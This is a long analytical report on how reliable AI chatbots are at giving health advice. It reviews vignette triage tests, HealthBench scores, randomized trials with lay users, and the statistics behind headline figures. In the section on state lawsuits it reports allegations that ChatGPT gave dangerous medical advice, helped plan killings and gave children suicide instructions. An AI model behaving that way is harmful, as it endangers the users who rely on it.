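OpenAI chose the examples in *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, so it is unsurprising that they went well. In one, Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family thought she was tired. Santoso entered the symptoms and the advice her mother had already received, and ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, found it was high and went to the hospital. OpenAI reports that she has since recovered 95% of the vision in that eye.

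This is the reverse of what Winters describes. ChatGPT recognized an emergency that the family had missed, and they acted on its warning. The advice quite possibly saved some of her sight. But OpenAI published neither the conversation nor any medical records, and the mother might have gone to the hospital the next day anyway. A web search for "sudden vision loss" might also have alarmed the family.

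In the other story, an insurer refused to pay for a treatment that doctors had recommended to Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease. He used ChatGPT to find studies and write a literature review for his appeal, which he won in arbitration. This was a safer use of a chatbot than asking for a diagnosis, because his doctors had already chosen the treatment and other people could check the studies. Kaplan later used ChatGPT to review his medications, and OpenAI says it flagged risks to his kidneys and possible drug interactions. It is unknown whether any of these would have harmed him.

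### The state lawsuits

Several states have also sued OpenAI, with medical advice as one complaint among many. Florida was first, on 1 June 2026. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the suit alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice, helped people plan killings and gave children instructions for suicide. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office argues that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT for managing users' healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong.

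On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits, share lawyers and used long identical passages, so the complaints are not eight independent investigations. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting with violence or suicide.

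OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It listed parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age, which would do little for a 55-year-old with a blood clot. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

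The only ruling so far in Florida's case came in September, when a federal judge returned it to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice. California followed in November, but its suit is about cybersecurity incidents, not health, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

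### Why cases give no rate

The bromide case shows that a person can come to serious harm after consulting a chatbot, and Santoso's story suggests that a person can also benefit. Two individual cases don't show how common either outcome is. The rate of harm can't be calculated because the number of people harmed and the number who had similar conversations are both unknown.

Most harms probably never reach a journal or a court. A patient may not mention the chatbot or realize that its advice was bad, and a busy doctor may not write the case up. The cases that do appear are unusual. Medical editors are interested in bromism because it is rare, and few would want a report about a man who rested his sprained ankle on ChatGPT's advice and recovered.

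A few published cases could therefore reflect very different rates of harm. Suppose that each week one in a million of ChatGPT's 200 million health users came to serious harm because of its advice. That would be about 10,000 people a year. If doctors wrote up one case in 1,000, journals would publish about ten a year. If harm were 100 times rarer but doctors wrote up one case in ten, journals would publish the same number.

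ChatGPT has so many users that some will, by coincidence, have a bad health outcome after a conversation. Thousands of people will have a heart attack this year within a week of asking it about their health, regardless of what it told them. Recoveries can also mislead, since most people who ask a chatbot about a cough would have got better without asking.

Researchers could estimate how often chatbots help or harm their users by drawing a random sample of health conversations, finding out what happened to the people afterwards and comparing them with similar people who hadn't asked a chatbot. OpenAI and Microsoft have the conversations but usually don't know what happened to the users. Hospitals have that information, but they seldom know what their patients asked a chatbot. People who have connected their medical records to ChatGPT could in principle provide both, if they agreed to take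 part.

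## How chatbots perform on written medical cases

Researchers usually test how often chatbots answer health questions correctly by using invented cases. Doctors write a short description of a case, called a vignette, and agree on the correct answer. The researchers then give the vignette to a chatbot and score its reply.

Written cases test what a chatbot can do with a complete description of a patient. Each case, or vignette, gives the patient's age, history and symptoms in a sensible order, sometimes with lab results. No patient takes part in the conversation, so the test doesn't capture the details patients would forget or get wrong. The chatbot usually can't ask questions either, so a bad score may partly reflect the test's design.

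### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known test of this kind, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026, the day before KFF began its March poll. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls it the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. The researchers ran the main test from 9 to 11 January, within days of the product's launch. According to their log, the underlying model was gpt-5-mini in its "thinking" mode.

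The researchers wrote 30 scenarios across 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added vital signs, examination findings and lab results, which made 60 vignettes. For each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

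Three of the authors, all physicians, had independently assigned the correct levels using clinical guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level. For the other half, which the researchers call edge cases, either of two neighboring levels was acceptable.

The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, once for every combination of four details: whether the patient was Black or White, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This gave 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

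These are the results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct answer:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency room now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. Any program that tends to give moderate advice will produce this pattern, because it will often be right about B and C and wrong about A and D.

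The over-triage was mostly harmless. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent none of the non-urgent patients to the emergency room and typically erred by suggesting an unnecessary appointment. One of the four non-urgent scenarios was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, which the study's doctors thought the patient could monitor at home. ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care in 31 of 32 responses, and many doctors would probably do the same.

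ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than necessary in 95% of the non-urgent cases when it had only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when it also had lab results and vital signs, which most people at home don't have.

### Two emergencies behind the 52%

The 52% under-triage rate is 33 of 64 responses. All 64 came from just four vignettes, two versions each of an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous complication of diabetes.

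| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Under-triaged, with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The headline figure could have been very different if the researchers had chosen another lung problem.

Sixteen variations of one case provide much less information than 16 independent cases. If a chatbot misjudges an asthma attack in a man, it will very likely misjudge the same attack in a woman, so the second answer adds little.

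The 52% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 70 points, which includes every rate from 0% to 100%. The margin is this wide because the rates for the four vignettes were 94%, 81%, 31% and 0%. Their average has a standard error of about 22 points, and with only four rates, the 95% margin is about three times that. If the 64 responses were independent, the margin would be about 12 points. Even the 70-point estimate treats two versions of the same asthma attack as separate cases.

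During peer review, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real life, because the researchers picked the cases rather than sampling them from real patients. OpenAI may also have been running a different version of the model on 27 January, when the extra tests took place.

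ChatGPT Health recognized emergencies with unmistakable signs but had trouble when the patient still looked fairly well and the danger was in how the illness was likely to progress.

### One vignette in detail

In the DKA case, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes is very thirsty, urinating a lot and feeling slightly sick. The patient is alert and can keep down sips of water. In DKA, the body has too little insulin to use glucose properly, so it burns fat instead, producing acids called ketones that build up in the blood.

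The version with measurements includes lab results just posted to the patient's online portal. Glucose is 320 mg/dL (the normal range given is 70–100) and the main blood ketone is 2.8 mmol/L (normally below 0.4). The blood is slightly too acidic, with a pH of 7.31 (normally 7.35–7.45), and bicarbonate, which neutralizes acid, is low. Potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, are normal. Ramaswamy and colleagues say these results meet the American Diabetes Association's criteria for DKA, though they are close to the cutoffs. The correct answer is D.

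The prompt requires ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message, explain the results in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It must choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

In 11 of the 16 variations it chose D, and in the other five it chose C. It interpreted the lab results correctly in those five. One reply correctly described them as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" (DKA) but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, citing the normal potassium and the patient's alertness as reassuring. Even mild DKA needs emergency treatment because it can get worse quickly.

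When it had no lab results, ChatGPT Health sent the same patient to the emergency room every time. The tests that confirmed the emergency also included some normal values, which seem to have caused its errors. Four of the five errors were for patients described as Black, but with so few responses, that could easily be chance. Across all the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, it recommended less urgent care than needed in 17% of responses for Black patients and 14% for White patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one.

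The asthma errors were similar. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and could breathe out at only about 60% of their best speed. Their blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. Fast breathing during an asthma attack normally lowers it, so a raised level suggests that the patient's breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

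### When a companion plays down the symptoms

In another widely quoted result, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). Reading this as "12 times as likely to give less urgent advice" is wrong in several ways.

The result applies only to the edge cases. In those, the advice differed from its baseline four times as often with a reassuring companion (32 of 240 responses, or 13%) as without one (8 of 240, or 3%). These counts give an odds ratio of (32/208) / (8/232), or about 4.5. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% range 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same case. It is larger because the advice shifted easily in some cases and hardly at all in others.

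The 11.7 also counts shifts in either direction. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care, including between 13 and 21 of the 32 that occurred with a companion. Most of these shifts toward less urgent care probably did little harm, since only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the lowest level the doctors considered safe. In the clear cases that needed prompt care, under-triage was a little less common with a reassuring companion (13%) than without (18%), though the difference could be chance.

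### The reviewers' objections

In the reviews and replies that Nature Medicine published, one reviewer doubted that vignettes written by doctors resemble what patients type, and pointed out that people in a real emergency are more likely to call 911 than to open a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standardized text to isolate the effect of details such as race. They also argued that some people will inevitably consult a free, round-the-clock tool during an emergency, and that missing even a few emergencies could do serious harm when so many people use the tool.

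Another reviewer objected that only four vignettes were emergencies, and recommended letting ChatGPT Health answer in its own words. The researchers added the textbook emergencies and acknowledged the fixed format as a limitation, but didn't test free-form answers or any other wording of the prompt. The reviewer was still not entirely satisfied, and wrote that ChatGPT Health seemed to do better on emergencies than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer added that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", since most of the variations barely changed the output.

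Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rates are probably a lower bound, because real patients give messier and less complete information. That is plausible, but real patients can also answer questions, which the prompt did not allow.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower made a similar point, telling Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, rather than for giving a verdict on a single message.

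### Does the answer format cause the errors?

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format caused the triage failures. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The paper's first experiment used an asthma case written for the study and compared making the models choose a letter with letting them answer freely. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When these models could answer in their own words, each recommended it in all 25 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation fixes the models' triage.

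The researchers have since withdrawn that claim, because a more careful experiment gave the opposite result. They used the 60 original vignettes, in the version where the patient was a White man with no reassuring companion and no obstacle to care. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, both Claude models and both Gemini models. They also had each case rewritten as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

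| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 84% | 21% |

The models did worse on the emergencies when they could answer freely than when they had to use a fixed format. The fixed format therefore can't explain the Mount Sinai result in the way OpenAI's objection implies, though none of these models is ChatGPT Health.

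The 50% in the table makes the models' advice look worse than it was. All the under-triaged answers were graded C ("within 24–48 hours"), but in them the models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For the DKA case without lab results, they said it looked like DKA, told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and advised going to the emergency room if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no option between C and D ("now"), so the two AI models that graded the answers had to choose one for same-day advice, and they chose C. When the tested models had to pick a letter for the same message, they chose D every time.

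Another problem with the asthma case is that the physician who audited the replication didn't agree that a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses had to go to the emergency room. If that physician is right, 28 of the original 33 errors may not have been errors. One doctor's opinion doesn't overturn the judgment of three, but the 52% figure depends heavily on this one disputed label.

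Researchers do not yet know whether the ban on follow-up questions lowered the scores. In a small test on asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), adding the ban changed the result by at most one response in ten for any model. But the test had no patient to answer questions, so allowing them couldn't help much. Of the free-text answers, 37% asked the patient something directly and 60% gave advice that depended on facts the model didn't have. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's replies so that researchers can score the end of the conversation instead of the beginning.

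### Tests with everyday health questions

People ask chatbots about more than triage. Researchers from Penn State were due to present a broader test at a conference in Montreal in June 2026. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reported nearly 76% accuracy, which implies an error in about one answer in four.

The models were very old by then. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) collected 212 prompts and answers from a university competition in which participants used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 8B. The 34 participants were staff and students, who could ask about real or imaginary problems. One prize went to the answer most likely to cause harm, so some participants had a reason to provoke bad advice. Nine physicians judged the answers. The 76% is a reasonable measure of how those models did in that contest, but weak evidence of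 how the chatbots people use now would do.

Chatbots did worse in a test by Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that five chatbots answered just over half of 250 questions correctly, and that Tiller considered a fifth of the wrong answers, or about a tenth of all answers, dangerous. But CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers designed the questions to push chatbots toward misinformation. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses and relevant to people who already believe a medical myth, but they aren't a good way to estimate the error rate for someone who asks what a cholesterol result means.

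### HealthBench

The best-known test made by an AI developer is OpenAI's HealthBench, which contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. The Decoder reports that OpenAI created it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. For each conversation, doctors listed what a reply should and shouldn't contain. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't contain. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

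Suppose a question about chest pain has three desirable items worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a penalty of 5 for recommending a particular drug. A reply that includes the first and third items but recommends the drug earns 10 + 4 − 5 = 9 of 20 points, or 45%. An entirely accurate reply can still score below 100% because it omits an item, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of replies are correct.

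An AI model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applies HealthBench to Google's AI search summaries, checked this grader on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.71, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.68. The grader seems about as reliable as a doctor, but doctors often disagree about what counts as a good answer.

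Scores on the original HealthBench rose quickly and then seem to have leveled off. In 2025, OpenAI reported 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. LLM Reference's *HealthBench*, a page on a website that tracks published scores, lists 56% to 57% for the three GPT-5.6 models in June 2026. The newer scores are adjusted for length, because longer answers can earn points by mentioning more things. But the top GPT-5.6 model also scored 56% before the adjustment, so the adjustment doesn't explain the lack of progress. The model may score lower than o3 because its answers are shorter.

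OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, shows a clearer gain. It consists of 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with chatbots, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on an AI diagnosis system. About a third come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's, gives the scores from April 2026:

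| Who or what wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference. The physicians scored low despite having unlimited time and internet access. This may be partly because the scoring gives more points for covering everything on a list than for the short, sufficient answers that busy doctors tend to give. OpenAI also wrote the test and ran it on its own models. The questions come from clinicians, who know which details matter, so the scores may not carry over to patients.

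### Whether errors have fallen

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could be a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.3%, and its automated monitors can count only the problems they detect. In the same post, a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above those written by other physicians. They also found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed.

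Results on the Mount Sinai vignettes show much less sign of progress. The six models in the Australian replication gave acceptable answers to 82% of the vignettes, compared with 80% for ChatGPT Health in January on the same prompts. There may not be much room left to improve if some of the remaining "errors" are really disagreements among doctors. The models tested are also out of date, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

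Among the emergencies, the models most often missed the asthma attack described only by its symptoms. ChatGPT Health chose the correct answer, D, once in 16 tries, and the newer models did so 4 times in 12 with the original prompt. Over-triage, or advising more urgent care than needed, also persists, and it was somewhat more common than under-triage in the replication's free-text answers.

Models are also still bad at signaling when they might be wrong. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that newer chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 psychiatric emergencies they under-triaged.

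## What happens when ordinary people use chatbots in experiments

A woman who asks a chatbot about a headache may go to the emergency room because of the reply, stay home because of it, or do what she would have done anyway. Tests on written cases can't show which of these happened, and neither can polls, because people who choose to ask a chatbot differ from people who don't.

When researchers decide at random who gets a chatbot, the groups will on average be similar in age, anxiety and education, and in traits nobody measured. If their decisions then differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot must be the cause. If ordinary people also type the questions and make the decisions themselves, the result reflects anything that goes wrong between having a symptom and acting on the chatbot's reply.

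### The Oxford trial

Researchers at the University of Oxford led the main trial of this kind. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Nature Medicine published their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Participants played the patient, usually in two scenarios. For each, they chose the service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to that choice. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario. Naming at least one condition on that list counted as a correct answer.

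The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to see how well they did without a person in between.

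| | Models given the full scenario | Participants using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

The 47% for the control group comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. Bean and colleagues instead report an odds ratio of 1.76, meaning the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 47% is odds of about 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives the chatbot users odds of 0.50, or a chance of about 33.5%. The control group was about 1.4 times as likely to name a relevant condition, which is still a big difference. The 95% range for the odds ratio, 1.45 to 2.13, makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

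The four groups did about the same at choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 6 points, so any of the chatbots could have helped or harmed a little without the trial detecting it.

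In a summary on an Oxford website, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. Their trial supports this only for naming conditions. It found no difference in how well people chose which service to use, which matters more for a patient's safety because someone who goes to the emergency room with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor.

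### Where the information was lost

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

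The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full scenario. Missing information probably explains much of the drop. Different questions may also explain some of it, because the researchers asked the models to name every relevant condition, while a participant might only have asked what to do.

Participants also often failed to use the chatbot's correct suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but only about 34% of participants' final answers contained one, so at most half of the people who received a correct suggestion can have used it.

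Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, only slightly more accurate than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

In some of the stranger mistakes, one model gave too much weight to a passing mention of Saudi Arabia, and another recommended that someone in the UK call part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. Participants also steered the models badly, for example by asking the leading question of whether stress could be causing the symptoms. But one participant with the kidney stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

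In the trial's best-known example, two people described the same brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them it might be a migraine or tension headache, and suggested rest in a dark room and an over-the-counter painkiller. It told the other to go to the emergency room, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, and Bean told the newspaper that such small differences in wording have very big effects.

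The word "suddenly" should make a difference, because an abrupt, severe headache is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. GPT-4o's reply to the first person was still dangerous, since a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, a detail the first participant had no way of knowing to include.

### Whether better models would help

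All three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe the models people use now. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but they argue that the main weakness is in how people and models interact, so it could remain even in models with more medical knowledge.

The models had enough knowledge to support much better answers than participants got from them. The researchers gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The questions covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also ran 300 simulated conversations with GPT-4o playing the patient in place of the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right course of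 action 57% of the time, far better than the human participants.

This argument works well for naming conditions, where the models alone were right 95% of the time, but less well for choosing a course of action, which the models often got wrong themselves. Llama 3 chose correctly in only 49% of its attempts, not significantly better than the people using it. If every participant had copied the model's choice, the average score would have risen from about 43% to 56%. A model that judged urgency better could raise that 56%, even if people communicated with it no better.

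Technical changes may also solve problems in how people and chatbots interact. If patients leave out important details, developers can train a chatbot to ask for them. If people can't choose among three suggested conditions, a chatbot could list the most dangerous one first and say plainly what to do about it. Finding out whether this works will require new trials, not just better exam scores.

The role-playing is another reason for caution. Participants were paid £2.25 to respond to descriptions of symptoms they didn't have, so they couldn't draw on experience when a chatbot asked about something the scenario didn't cover. That probably put the chatbot groups at a greater disadvantage than people using a search engine, which doesn't ask follow-up questions. But the scenarios also described the symptoms in plain words, while a real patient has to notice them first. It is hard to say whether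 chatbots would do better or worse with people who are actually ill.

The trial compared chatbots with the web, including a good public health website, rather than with no help. This is a sensible comparison for most people, since anyone who can open ChatGPT can also search, but it doesn't show that chatbots are useless to someone who would otherwise have looked up nothing. The comparison is also dated, because AI search summaries were in limited use in 2024 and a control group today would see them constantly.

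### A trial that gave ChatGPT the whole case

A German trial removed one of the obstacles the Oxford participants faced. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues gave each of 600 people one of 27 cases in March 2024. Real patients had written the cases about their own symptoms while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating themselves. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and could change their choice.

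The researchers entered the complete case into ChatGPT themselves and showed participants its reply, so no participant could leave out a symptom.

| Advice from | People | Right before the advice | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 299 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 301 | 53.2% | 64.5% |

The ChatGPT result supports the Oxford finding and suggests that complete information alone wouldn't have been enough. The Ada result is more encouraging because it shows that a program can improve ordinary people's decisions. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and the people who saw its advice came fairly close to that rate.

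Part of the explanation may be that ChatGPT's own advice was less accurate. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models on their own chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases, and lay people in 47% to 62%. A chatbot that is only slightly more accurate than its user can't help much, especially if the user sometimes ignores good advice. The symptom apps' accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90%, so Ada's result is a poor guide to how other apps perform.

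The way the advice was presented may also matter. Kopka, Wang and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used one of the two programs. Some complained of generic replies, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. When the program contradicted their own view, participants tended to treat the problem as more urgent and decide to see a doctor.

A much larger trial in China could show whether newer models do better. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compares DeepSeek's v3 and r1 models with ordinary search engines. The 6,360 participants each read one of 48 cases, gave a first answer, used their assigned tool and answered again. The trial ran from April to July 2025, but its registry entry contains no results.

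The researchers excluded people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but excluded people in the search group only if they finished in under three. When the results appear, the stricter cutoff could make DeepSeek look better than it is, because people who rush probably give worse answers. But the difference in cutoffs may just reflect that a conversation takes longer than a search.

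### Chatbots that ask questions first

Google researchers tried to fix the problem of incomplete information by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask about a person's situation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared it with the ordinary model by having 130 US adults discuss their own health questions with both, in random order.

90% of the ordinary model's first replies contained no question, while 88% of the modified model's contained a specific one, such as whether the person had recently had an infection, surgery or an injury. People who wanted to know what was causing their symptoms exchanged more messages with the modified model (an average of 5.0 turns, compared with 3.3). They rated it more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which model to use next time.

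Getting people to answer the chatbot's questions was harder than getting the model to ask them. In an earlier round with 11 people, the chatbot placed its questions inside or after long replies, and almost nobody responded to them. One person took them as rhetorical questions to think about. The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, so the questions stood alone in the chat. They changed the layout and the model at the same time, so their results can't show which change improved the conversations.

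The study addresses a cause of failure that Bean and colleagues identified, but it doesn't overturn their result. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction but didn't check whether participants correctly understood what was wrong or what to do. More relevant information should help, but in the Oxford trial most of the loss came after the model had already mentioned a correct condition.

A larger Google study tested the use of chatbots to prepare for real appointments. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to a plain chatbot or to one that followed a set plan. The second chatbot asked about the upcoming visit, explained what to expect and helped write a list of questions for the doctor. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study ran from November 2025 to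 May 2026, and the researchers analyzed conversations with 802 US adults.

Of the people who answered a survey afterwards, 74% felt prepared for their visit after using the planned version, compared with 57% after the plain chatbot. Three primary care clinicians, who didn't know the study's design, reviewed 272 completed conversations. They judged the preparation comprehensive in 67% of conversations with the planned version and 51% with the plain one. They rated safety similarly high for both.

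The evidence is weaker than one might expect from a trial of 5,960 people. Most of the people Google's team randomized never started a conversation, and the researchers excluded many of those who did, usually because they hadn't discussed health. They kept 46% of conversations with the planned version and 37% of those with the plain one. Selecting people by what they did after randomization can make the groups unequal. Only 79 survey responses came from people with the plain chatbot, so the 17-point gap in feeling prepared has a margin of error of about 12 points.

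Both groups had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one is better than writing a list on paper. It does show that instructions can make the same model more useful, which is some evidence that the Oxford results are not a fixed limit. Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the patients', so a conversation that left a patient feeling well prepared was not reliably one that a clinician thought was good.

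### Experiments with real patients

The largest experiment ran for a month in a public hospital in China and covered more than 10,000 visits. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their outpatient appointments and compared their care with that of the same doctors' patients who got no offer.

Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the share of visits that ended in a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower among everyone offered it, against a baseline of 87%. The share that included diagnostic tests was 2.7 points higher, against a baseline of 23%.

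These averages include the 83% who ignored the offer. If the offer affected only the people who took it up, using the chatbot reduced prescriptions by about 27 points (4.6 / 0.17) and increased testing by about 16 points (2.7 / 0.17). The patients who chose to use it were more often young, male and employed, and the effects might not be the same for the rest.

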